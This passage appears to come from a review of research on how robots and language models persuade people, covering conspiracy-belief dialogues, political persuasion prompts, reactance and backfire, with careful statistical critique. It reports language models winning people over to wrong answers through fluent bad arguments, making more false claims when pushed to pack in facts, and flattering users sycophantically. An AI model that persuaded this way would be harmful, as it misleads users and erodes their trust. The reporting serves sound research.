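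The researchers compared people's eating habits before the conversation with how they said they wanted to eat afterwards, on five-point scales. Their published differences imply these results relative to the group without Yuu:

| Yuu's role | Change compared with no second agent |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then became convinced | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Became convinced, no chat | −0.16 (not significant) |
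| Chatted first, stayed doubtful | −0.36 (significant) |

Adding a convinced companion therefore didn't reliably improve on the persuader alone. The convinced Yuu did much better than the doubtful one, as Sasaki and Inaba stress, but most of that gap comes from the harm the doubtful Yuu did. Participants' own acceptance rose sharply when Yuu became convinced. But in the first two turns, while Yuu was still raising objections, their acceptance had been lower than in the group without Yuu. Part of the rise may have been a recovery from doubts that Yuu had encouraged.

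The friendly chat seems to have mattered, since the convinced Yuu changed people's intentions more when they had talked to it first. But the chat also gave participants five extra turns about healthy habits, and no group had the chat without meeting Yuu again later. Before the experiment, every participant practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which probably made Yuu's change of mind more noticeable than it would be in ordinary use.

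### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these experiments' results comes from how clear the answer was. An adult who can see which line is longer doesn't need a robot's opinion and will follow it only to fit in. The adults in Vollmer's experiment evidently felt little need to fit in with small robots. A person who has to choose between two equally suitable words, or guess a stranger's income, can reasonably treat the robots' answers as evidence. But the adults in Brandstetter's experiment ignored the robots even when the lines were hard to distinguish, so ambiguity alone isn't enough to make people follow robots. They may have doubted that a robot could judge a line's length better than they could.

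People's views about what machines are good at could explain this. Pusceddu and colleagues cite research in which people trusted artificial agents more on analytical tasks than on social ones. Tsuchiya and Baba cite experiments in which people conformed more to robots when judging emotions than when doing simple visual tasks. These findings are compatible if people follow a machine when they are unsure of themselves and have no particular reason to think the machine is worse.

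Agreement also means something different for facts and for opinions. If three advisers agree about someone's income, that is evidence of what the income is, but if they agree that a tax is unfair, they may only share a value that the listener rejects. Tsuchiya and Baba describe an earlier study of social issues in which users did not treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability, and saw the agents as mere tools for computing or searching. Advice about masks can involve both facts and values. Whether masks reduce infections is a factual question, while whether a clinic should insist on them is partly a question of values. Agreement among a majority of robots could help answer the factual question if the robots were independent, but would have little bearing on the question of values.

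Who is in the majority matters most when people are trying to fit in. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 version of Asch's test in which public conformity was 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another. A trivial similarity can be enough to make people favour someone as one of their group. In experiments from 1971, people favoured strangers merely because an experimenter had told them that they and the strangers preferred the same abstract painter. People might therefore come to see a robot as part of their group fairly easily, perhaps through a friendly chat like Yuu's. Most of the robot experiments introduced the robots as strangers and didn't vary whether they belonged to the participant's group.

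A robot that cites a majority must also choose how to describe the group. "Most people" refers to nobody in particular, like the running count on Facebook. "Most patients at this clinic" refers to people in the visitor's situation, like the earlier guests in the hotel room, and the visitor can partly check the claim by looking around. The clinic would have to count its masked patients before the robot could honestly say that most of them wear masks. If only a third did, the true figure would give visitors a reason to leave their masks off.

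## Appeals and facts compared in conversations with language models

A designer who can't honestly say that most patients wear masks could have the robot explain why masks work. Lieto thinks scientific arguments have little chance of persuading sceptical or highly polarised people, who most need persuading, and at one point says they have none. He therefore wants agents to open with a shortcut, such as framing or authority, and leave the science for later. His example of the scientific approach is a conversation in which ChatGPT defends COVID-19 rules and vaccines with sound scientific reasons.

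Lieto hypothesises that facts alone fail with sceptics and that facts work better after an opening appeal. His three experiments tested neither claim, because none compared the appeals with scientific arguments. He also cites research on echo chambers in which simulated social media users became less extreme after repeatedly seeing other people's opinions. That research supports showing people varied views, but has little to do with whether appeals should come before facts.

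### Facts and conspiracy believers

Believers in conspiracy theories are a hard test for factual arguments. Many psychologists think that such beliefs meet needs, such as certainty or control, and that evidence therefore can't remove them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 American believers talk to the language model GPT-4 Turbo.

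Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model condensed the theory into one statement, and the person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model the person's reasons and rating, and told it to argue against the theory. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, the person rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic instead. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

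In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21 per cent after the conversation about the theory and by 1 per cent in the control group. The difference was 16.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment two months later and found no significant rebound in belief.

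The effect was smaller but still present among committed believers. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, though the interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4. It fell by 9.1 points among the tenth of participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general. Belief in theories about COVID-19, which probably attract some of the people InfoRob's designers were trying to reach, fell by 11.8 points.

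So facts can sometimes persuade sceptics, but some beliefs may still resist them. In Nautilus, the psychologist Kerem Oktar argues that certain beliefs tie people to their family, religion or party, and that we shouldn't expect information alone to change these much. The weaker result among people who cared most about their theory fits this view. People who distrusted institutions or AI also tended to change their minds less.

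Lieto may also be right about the kind of scientific argument he had in mind. Costello and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts at debunking failed because they were generic, while believers often know a lot about their theory and have their own reasons for it. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters if it relates to what people actually believe. InfoRob had a fixed set of sentences for everyone. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* offers some support for this explanation. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, 789 Americans took part in an experiment on conspiracy theories about it. A conversation with a language model reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with two control groups combined, one that read a fact sheet about the shooting and one that discussed something irrelevant. Because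 the control groups were combined, this figure doesn't show how much better the conversation was than reading the same facts.

### Taking the facts away

The experiments by Costello and colleagues measured the effect of a whole conversation, in which the model could use flattery, authority or other tactics as well as evidence. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to separate these effects. Belief fell when the model's aim of changing people's minds was not hidden, when people had to debate with it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence had no detectable effect.

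If participants were split equally among the versions, about 160 people experienced each one. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is then about 5 points, so persuasion without evidence might have a small effect, but is unlikely to have one as large as the 12 to 17 points in the original experiments.

This comes closest to testing Lieto's opening appeal by itself, and the appeal worked poorly. The test doesn't isolate framing, authority or popularity, because a model without evidence can also use sympathy or leading questions. It also doesn't cover Lieto's full sequence, in which an opening appeal might make later facts more effective. But the other versions show that sceptics will respond to facts without an opening appeal.

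### Eight prompts for political persuasion

In the largest comparison of tactics, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

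The researchers set each model's tactic through its prompt, as the designers of the Pepper study did, and chose the prompt at random for each conversation. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In an information prompt, they told it to lead with facts the user was unlikely to know and to cite studies and expert opinions. In a norms prompt, they asked for statistics on local support, signs of growing momentum and endorsements from respected figures. In a moral-reframing prompt, they told the model to find out what the user valued and present the issue in those terms.

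The basic prompt moved people 8.3 points towards the model's position, compared with the control group. The table shows how much each of the others added or took away, and how many checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the last of the three experiments:

| Prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 points | 21.8 |
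| Free choice of all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate (many kinds of argument) | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing (listen first, then give evidence) | −1.53 | 2.4 |

(The basic prompt produced 4.3 claims.)

Telling a model to concentrate on facts brings extra benefit, but telling it to concentrate on what others think does not. The result for norms is precise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.4 to +0.5 points. Appeals to popularity may still persuade, since people who heard from a norms-prompted model moved about 8 points, and a model with the basic prompt may cite majorities without being told to.

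Authority is harder to assess because no prompt tested it alone. The information prompt included expert opinions, the norms prompt included endorsements by authority figures, and the debate prompt listed authority among a dozen other kinds of argument. Moral reframing is also quite different from the gain and loss frames that a health robot might use, which reword an existing reason. A model that presents a tax as a matter of loyalty adds a new reason to support it.

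Deep canvassing partly resembles Lieto's sequence, since the prompt told the model to draw out the user's views and make the user feel understood before giving any evidence. It was the least effective of the eight. Listening differs from citing an authority, but the result shows that an opening without facts can make a conversation less persuasive, since it leaves less time for facts when the conversation is short.

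### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this ranking to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were so few prompts. The researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims. The information prompt also told models to use analogies and answer misconceptions, so some of its success may have come from those instructions.

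The norms prompt doesn't fit this explanation well. In the last experiment it led models to make 7.6 more claims than the basic prompt, which at 0.30 points each should have added about 2.3 points. Instead, people moved 0.9 points less than with the basic prompt (p = 0.049). The norms prompt had done slightly better than the basic one in the earlier experiments, so part of the shortfall may be chance. But if many of the extra claims were about what other people think, they may have persuaded people less than claims about the policy itself.

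The study also suggests that opponents respond to facts. An average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants, though opponents had more room to move.

A serious drawback of fact-heavy persuasion is that more of the facts are wrong. With the information prompt, 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make up evidence whenever that would help, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model prompted to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

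A clinic could avoid much of this problem by giving its robot a list of verified facts about masks, though the robot would then present fewer facts per conversation. The clinic should also expect some of the effect to fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, people retained only 36 to 42 per cent of their original change, much less than people retained two months after the conspiracy conversations.

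### Advisers that are right or wrong

More facts help an argument whether its position is true or false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned.

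| Experiment | Comparison | Share who ended with the adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Adviser right or wrong four times before, with the correct answer shown each time | 95% or 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | The same, but without showing the correct answers | 90% or 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Conversation or a one-line hint | 42% or 17% |
| 4 (386 people online) | Language model or human adviser | 83% or 65% |

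(The first three rows describe the fifth question, on which the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The last row covers all five.)

The hint in the third experiment was close to a bare appeal to the adviser's authority, because it gave an answer with no reasons under the words "The LLM Assistant says". A conversation changed more than twice as many minds as the hint did, even though participants started with the right answer and were, on average, 95 per cent sure of it. Since the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer, the extra influence came from bad arguments, delivered fluently in a conversation where users could question them.

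### Authority, flattery and odds ratios

Jones and colleagues then looked for tactics associated with success. They had GPT-5.5 label all 3,563 conversations for 14 features, including flattery and appeals to authority, after checking a sample of its labels against their own. Only 6 per cent of conversations included appeals to authority. Among conversations in which the user began by disagreeing with a language model, the odds of success were lower when the conversation included appeals to authority (odds ratio 0.56) and higher when it included flattery (1.55).

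The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. Suppose a model without either tactic persuades 70 per cent of users:

> odds without the tactic: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33
> with an appeal to authority: 2.33 × 0.56 = 1.31, or 57 per cent
> with flattery: 2.33 × 1.55 = 3.62, or 78 per cent

In this example, an odds ratio of 0.56 means that the success rate falls from 70 to 57 per cent, not by 44 per cent.

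The tactics weren't randomly assigned, so these results don't show that robots should stop citing experts and start paying compliments. The models chose tactics partly in response to the user, and they cited authorities more often when the user disagreed at the outset. That initial disagreement can't explain the odds ratio, because every user in the comparison disagreed at the outset. But some users resisted more strongly than others, and a model may cite an authority because its other arguments are failing.

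An invented example shows how much this could matter. Of 1,000 users who disagree, 700 are easy-going and 300 are stubborn. The model persuades 80 per cent of the easy-going users and 40 per cent of the stubborn ones, and citing an authority makes no difference to either group. But the model cites one to 4 per cent of easy-going users and 15 per cent of stubborn ones:

| | Easy-going users | Stubborn users | Persuaded |
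|---|---|---|---|
| Authority cited | 28 | 45 | 55% |
| No authority cited | 672 | 255 | 69% |

The odds ratio is again 0.56, although the appeal had no effect at all.

Another label, for phrases that acknowledge the user's view, such as "that's a common thought", had an even lower odds ratio of 0.39. People say such things when they are answering an objection, so these phrases too may mainly be a sign that the user had one. When Jones and colleagues analysed the tactics together and allowed for whether users had disagreed or asked probing questions during the conversation, the link between authority and failure was no longer significant.

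The evidence on flattery is somewhat better. Its odds ratio rose to 1.83 in the joint analysis. To exclude compliments that reward a user for agreeing, the researchers also analysed the model's first message alone, where flattery had an odds ratio of 2.49. This fits the experiment in which a robot complimented care workers on their expertise, but it doesn't prove that flattery persuades, because a user whose opening message invites praise may also be easier to persuade.

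### Arguing opposite sides aloud

Most of these conversations took place in text, but in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain spoke aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without talking to the model. The researchers told the model to defend one side or the other, or gave it no position, and never told it to persuade anyone.

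People moved 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38 points the other way when it argued that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned position, it moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Another language model then labelled the transcripts:

| | "Not far enough" | "Too far" | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence or examples | 98% | 88% | 73% |
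| Engaged with the user's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 74% |
| Behaved sycophantically | 87% | 87% | 98% |

On the "too far" side, the model hedged in 89 per cent of conversations and changed the subject in 55 per cent, both well above the rates in the other groups. It engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 83 per cent on the "not far enough" side, where it was more persuasive. But the two sides also differed in the arguments available and in how well they suited GPT-4o's leanings, so the transcripts can't show that better engagement caused the larger shift. The labels didn't include appeals to authority or popularity.

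Sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with users or softening every challenge to them, had no significant association with opinion change. This does not necessarily contradict the result for flattery, because nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. If the analysis used the raw opinion scale, as the study's main analysis did, any help sycophancy gave to one side would also tend to cancel out its help to the other. Sycophancy was associated with higher ratings of the model's persuasiveness, so a designer who relied on those ratings would have thought it was effective.

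### From chatbots to robots

None of these models had a body, but factual arguments may also persuade people when a robot delivers them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations work even when people take the AI for a human, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on knowing that a machine is speaking. If the effect comes mostly from the counterarguments, a robot that uses the same ones should be persuasive too, unless its voice, face or movements distract from them.

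Packing a conversation with facts would be harder to transfer to robots. Someone listening to a robot in a noisy waiting room can't take in 20 claims in nine minutes and go back over the unclear ones, as a reader can. Frantzi and colleagues' experiment shows that speech can change opinions, though they note that few studies have compared it with text. Many robots also have time for only a sentence or two before the visitor walks away. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will sit through long, demanding conversations outside paid surveys. In their experiments, a single 200-word message moved people's opinions 6 to 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as a conversation with the same model.

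Advice about masks combines a factual question with a request to act. The factual part resembles the conspiracy conversations, in which people had mistaken beliefs that evidence could correct. These studies measured agreement rather than compliance, so their results may not apply to the request.

Robot laboratories can't run studies as large as these, but they can detect larger effects with fewer people. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, detecting the 2.3-point advantage of the information prompt would take about 700 people for each version of the robot. Detecting an effect as large as that of the conspiracy conversations would take about 50 in each group. With 100 sceptics, a laboratory could therefore test whether a robot changes their minds about masks by answering their own objections, though InfoRob's designers found sceptics hard to recruit.

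## When an appeal lowers agreement

A robot's appeal to popularity, such as "Most people have had the vaccine", would backfire if it left a vaccine refuser agreeing with vaccination less than before. Augello and colleagues reported a backfire in one of their two accounts of InfoRob's appeal to popularity. An appeal that has no effect, or a smaller effect than another appeal, is easy to mistake for a backfire.

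Suppose refusers rate the statement "Vaccination protects the people around me" from 1 to 10, before and after a conversation with a robot. One group hears plain advice, another hears the same advice with an authority, and a third hears it with a majority. The last three rows of this invented example are alternative results for the third group:

| What people heard | Before | After | Change | Effect of the appeal |
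|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice (control) | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 | |
| Authority | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Popularity, if it has no effect | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Popularity, if it has a smaller effect | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Popularity, if it backfires | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

In the last row agreement rises, but the appeal has backfired, because people would have agreed more if the robot hadn't mentioned the majority. If agreement falls, but the control group's ratings fall just as far, perhaps because people were tired of the robot, the appeal had no effect. An experimenter who compared popularity only with authority couldn't tell the last three rows apart, since popularity does worse than authority in all of them.

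*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* distinguishes people who resist a robot's request from those who don't respond because they didn't notice or understand it. A louder or clearer request may help the second group, but it is unlikely to win over people who are resisting.

### Reactance to pressure

The best-known explanation for backfire is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. Applied to a health robot, the theory has four steps:

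1. A visitor feels free to decide about vaccination.
2. The robot seems to threaten that freedom, for example by saying "You have to get vaccinated."
3. The visitor becomes angry and thinks of counterarguments.
4. The visitor restores the freedom by refusing or by doing the opposite.

According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, people can restore their freedom more indirectly by disparaging whoever threatened it. A visitor who calls the robot a stupid machine may be doing this.

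Reactance can weaken a message without reversing it, because a message backfires only when reactance outweighs everything persuasive about it. *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* cites research by Dillard, Kim and Li on frightening advertisements about sugary drinks, which would have been 17 per cent more persuasive without reactance. This implies that the advertisements still persuaded people on balance, although the researchers saw a risk that fear would erode support for restrictions on the drinks.

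Robots can provoke reactance. In *The Dominant Robot*, Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010) had people program a washing machine while a robot advised them. Strongly threatening advice caused more reactance than mildly threatening advice, and people were angriest when the robot also had a different goal from theirs. People also did more to restore their freedom after the stronger threats, and reactance statistically explained part of this effect.

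*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) tested fifteen ways for a cleaning robot to get people to make room for it. In two online experiments, with 61 and 93 people, friendly and neutral strategies were more acceptable and effective than negative ones. Threats and commands led to reactance and fear. Reactance may also explain why Pepper was less persuasive when it ran the experiment.

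A robot's manner can matter as well as its words. Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance*, compared three levels of social agency, meaning how far the source of the advice behaves like a social being. The ranking in the last column comes from Augello and colleagues, who discuss the experiment as a warning for designers of persuasive robots:

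| Social agency | How people received the advice | Reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Text on a screen, with no robot | Middle |
| Medium | A robot with a human-like face, a voice and blinking eyes | Lowest |
| High | A robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with emotion | Highest |

The robot with few cues caused less reactance than text alone, apparently because people found its advice less forceful. The expressive robot caused the most, especially among people who felt involved in the task. *Poker Face Influence* (2018) describes the same three-way comparison in a decision-making game and also reports the least reactance to the robot with few cues. The designs are so similar that the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

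Augello and colleagues attribute the expressive robot's poor result to its strongly emotional voice and the excessive pressure it put on people to change their choices. If they are right, the problem was forceful speech rather than expressiveness in general, and a robot that moved its head while talking calmly might have done better. All three versions tried to persuade people, so we can rank them against one another but can't tell whether any of them backfired.

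Other results don't fit a simple rule about social cues. In an online test of washing-machine advice, people felt less reactance to plain text than to the same text beside a picture or film of a robot. The title of an earlier paper by Ghazali and colleagues, *Pardon the rude robot: Social cues diminish reactance to high controlling language*, is nearly the opposite of their 2018 finding.

In *Social robots as decision-making companions*, Ghazali, Hafizalshah and colleagues (2025) had a small robot advise 60 people during a game, using either controlling or milder language, with or without praise. People responded positively to all four versions. The researchers recommend combining controlling language with praise, but the results don't justify this, because people responded similarly to both kinds of language and, if the four groups were equal, each had only 15 people.

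### Pulled towards the average

An appeal to popularity can also backfire without annoying anyone. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues left messages on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California. Each message gave the household's electricity use, its neighbours' average use, and ways to save energy. On the messages for a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more.

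| Household's earlier use | Message | Before (kWh a day) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Schultz and colleagues explain the third row as a boomerang effect. People treat the average as a standard and dislike deviating from it in either direction, so a household that learns it uses less than its neighbours starts to use more. The happy face prevents this by showing approval of below-average use.

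When the message had no face, the 64 high users together saved about 78 kWh a day and the 79 low users together used about 70 kWh more, leaving an average saving of 0.05 kWh per household. With the faces, the average saving was about 0.6 kWh. The plain message may have had two opposite effects, which the overall average alone would not show.

However, every group received a message. Unusually low readings tend to rise and unusually high ones tend to fall when researchers measure again, for example because a family that was away one week comes home the next. This would produce the same pattern even if nobody read the messages.

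Comparing the two groups of low users avoids that problem, since both started with equally low readings. Use rose by 0.65 kWh more in the group without the happy face, but by a rough calculation from the published statistics, this difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.15). Over the next three weeks the difference was 0.88 kWh and just significant (p ≈ 0.04), after the researchers had excluded 41 households that didn't stay on one side of the average. So the happy face probably helped. It's less certain that seeing only the average led low users to use more than they would have with no message, because the face may have caused the difference by encouraging the other group to save.

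Later trials did include households that received nothing. The letters Allcott analysed were energy reports from Opower, a company inspired by Schultz's experiment. They added signs of approval to the comparison with neighbours. Even the tenth of households that had used the least energy cut their use by 0.3 per cent rather than increasing it. These trials can't show how households would have responded to the comparison without the approval.

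In a clinic, the boomerang effect would be a risk for people who already follow the advice. A visitor who always wears a mask might stop on hearing that only 60 per cent of visitors wear one. To prevent this, the robot could add "and we really appreciate it when people do", or mention the figure only to visitors without masks. If few people wear masks but the number is growing quickly, the robot could mention the growth. In a 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues cite some evidence that such trends motivate people even when the current figure is low.

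### Majorities that people don't want to join

When they hear what most people do, some people picture the majority as a group they don't belong to, so they avoid behaving like its members.

Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found what looks like an example when they reanalysed data from Opower's trials in 2013. The energy reports reduced consumption overall, but consumption rose among politically conservative households that used more than the average, didn't donate to environmental organisations and didn't pay for renewable energy. Unlike the low users in San Marcos, these households moved away from the average, so the boomerang effect can't be the cause. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these households saw saving energy as the habit of a group they wanted to distance themselves from.

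This is better evidence of backfire than the original experiment, because some households received no report. But the result concerns a narrow subgroup, and the researchers inferred people's motives from their politics and purchases. These households might simply have resented a letter telling them they used too much.

### When the argument sounds like the best one available

A listener may also wonder why the robot mentions popularity at all. A health robot ought to know medical reasons for vaccination, so if it cites only vaccination's popularity, a listener might infer that the medical reasons are weak. Hahn and colleagues described this "faint praise" effect for reference letters.

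An invented example shows how this could lower belief. Suppose a refuser thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the vaccine is safe, and treats its popularity as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The refuser also thinks the robot would mention only popularity 10 per cent of the time if the vaccine were safe, because it would usually have something better to say, and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't:

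> combined likelihood ratio = 1.5 × (0.10 / 0.30) = 0.5
> posterior odds = 0.43 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21, or 18 per cent

The refuser's belief falls from 30 to 18 per cent, even though they accept that the vaccine is popular and that popularity counts in its favour. The same could happen when a robot cites only a famous person, but the robot can avoid this by also giving a medical reason.

No robot experiment seems to have tested this inference directly, but it is one possible explanation for the results of Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021). *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?* studied the effect of a robot's emotional appeal on people who think in terms of reasons.

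In an online study, 115 people watched a one-minute video in which the robot Pepper argued that robots could be good psychologists. In the emotional version, Pepper told the story of Lisa, a patient who had become severely depressed after losing her child. In the logical version, it gave four reasons, such as that other people's negative emotions don't affect it. Participants rated robot psychologists on four scales before and after the video, for a combined score between −12 and 12.

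Before the video, people also wrote down their opinions of robot psychologists. One of the researchers classified about 70 per cent of these opinions as emotional, such as those that expressed fear or rejected the idea outright, and the rest as logical, such as those that weighed pros and cons. According to the matching hypothesis, an appeal works best when it is the same kind, emotional or logical, as the attitude it targets.

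Alam and colleagues found a significant interaction between the type of appeal and the type of attitude (p = 0.014). They then separately analysed the people whose ratings fell. Among those with logical attitudes, the average drop was 7.1 points after the emotional story and 3.3 after the logical reasons (p = 0.04). They conclude that the emotional appeal backfired.

Sorting people by whether their agreement rose or fell is a mistake, because it undoes the random assignment and guarantees that one group will seem to show that the appeal backfired. Suppose an appeal raises everyone's agreement by 0.4 points, but random variation in people's answers gives the changes a standard deviation of 1.5. About 39 per cent of people would still give a lower rating afterwards. The drop of 7.1 points also comes from only nine people, judging by the published statistics.

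Those statistics make it possible to put the groups back together:

| Type of attitude | Average change after emotional story | Average change after logical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | −0.1 (39 people) | −1.7 (42 people) |
| Logical | −3.7 (16 people) | 0.0 (18 people) |

This supports the claim better than the original analysis does. Among people with logical attitudes, ratings were considerably worse after the emotional story than after the logical reasons, and by a rough calculation the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.03). But nobody watched a video without an appeal, so we can't tell how far ratings would have fallen without one. They fell by an average of 1.2 points across all 115 people, perhaps because people liked the idea of a robot therapist less once they had seen the robot on video.

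Pepper also used a different accent for each appeal, Indian for the story and British for the list of reasons, because early tests suggested that these voices suited them. The accents could therefore explain some of the difference in results.

The story is also poor evidence for robot therapy. After ten sessions with Pepper, Lisa is still in despair, and she has called the robot a useless piece of junk. Someone weighing the pros and cons could reasonably think less of robot psychologists after hearing it. The emotional appeal may have failed because of what this story implied, and not every emotional story would have that problem.

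### Backfire is rare when people hear facts

Many people first heard of backfire from research on political corrections. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that Iraq had possessed them. The finding became famous partly because it seemed to show that arguing with opponents was counterproductive.

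Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised topics, on which the effect should have been likely, but no correction backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backlash in three large survey experiments in which people read information that contradicted their views on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty.

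Unreliable measurement may explain some of the earlier results. In 2022, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues had two groups, of 388 and 532 people, rate 21 false claims twice. Some people read corrections between the two ratings. No claim backfired more often with a correction than without one. Apparent backfires were most common for claims that people rated inconsistently even without a correction, so many of these were probably noise.

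Some of the more worrying exceptions involved vaccines. In a 2014 trial with 1,759 American parents, Nyhan and colleagues corrected the myth that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Fewer parents believed the myth afterwards, but those with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Nyhan and Reifler found a similar pattern for the flu vaccine among people worried about side effects. When Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment in 2017, the correction didn't backfire.

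The conversations with language models also count against widespread backfire, since they persuaded even committed conspiracy believers and political opponents on average.

These studies are less reassuring about appeals to popularity, because a correction gives people a reason and leaves the decision to them, whereas a majority can feel like pressure. A robot that cites a majority may also give no other reason. The best evidence that appeals to popularity seldom backfire comes from direct tests of them. Language models prompted to emphasise social norms still persuaded people, and accurate figures on vaccine acceptance slightly raised intentions to get vaccinated. However, both results are averages and could hide a backfire among the small minority who firmly refuse a vaccine.

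### Popularity and vaccine refusers

Each proposed cause of backfire suggests a different remedy, which also makes it possible to test them:

| Cause | Does it fit vaccine refusers? | What the robot could change |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Plausible | Add "It's entirely your decision" |
| Pull towards the average | Unlikely | Give the exact percentage |
| Rejection of the group | Plausible | Cite people who once had the same doubts |
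| Suspicion that there is no better reason | Plausible if the robot gives no other reason | Give a medical reason first |

Reactance is plausible because vaccination affects people's own bodies and many refusers see it as a matter of personal freedom. Refusers are also likely to feel involved in the topic, and involvement made reactance stronger in Ghazali and colleagues' 2018 experiment. But "Most people have had the vaccine" is much milder than the threats, commands and forceful delivery that produced reactance in the robot experiments. None of the robot experiments described here used a majority to apply pressure.

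The pull towards the average should help the robot persuade a refuser, since moving towards the majority means getting vaccinated. It could make persuasion harder only if the refuser had overestimated how many people were vaccinated. Someone who thought the figure was 95 per cent might take "most people" to mean 60 or 70 per cent, and feel less unusual than before.

Among refusers who see the vaccinated majority as gullible or obedient, rejection of that group seems the most likely reason an appeal to popularity lowers agreement. The robot's statistic confirms to them that vaccination is something people unlike them do. But the evidence for this comes from research on electricity use, and nobody seems to have tested whether a robot can avoid the problem by citing a majority that refusers find more sympathetic. The robot would also need a true statistic about people who once shared the refuser's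 doubts, and there may not be one.

Users may suspect that a robot appealing to popularity has no better reason to give. This explanation fits a robot that opens with popularity, but it fits InfoRob less well, because InfoRob had already given other reasons to users who knew little about a topic.

An experimenter could compare plain advice, the basic appeal to popularity and versions of the appeal that each add one remedy. If the basic appeal produced less agreement than plain advice and the reminder about free choice removed the difference, reactance would be the likely cause. With 100 refusers in each of the six groups, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about one point on a ten-point scale. Asking people beforehand what share of the population they think is vaccinated would show who had overestimated it.

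Refusers may also resist without any of these processes. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists reluctance to change and concern about deception as motives alongside threats to freedom. Refusers who think the statistic is a lie have no reason to change their opinion in either direction, and the robot would have to show them where the number came from, since gentler wording wouldn't help.
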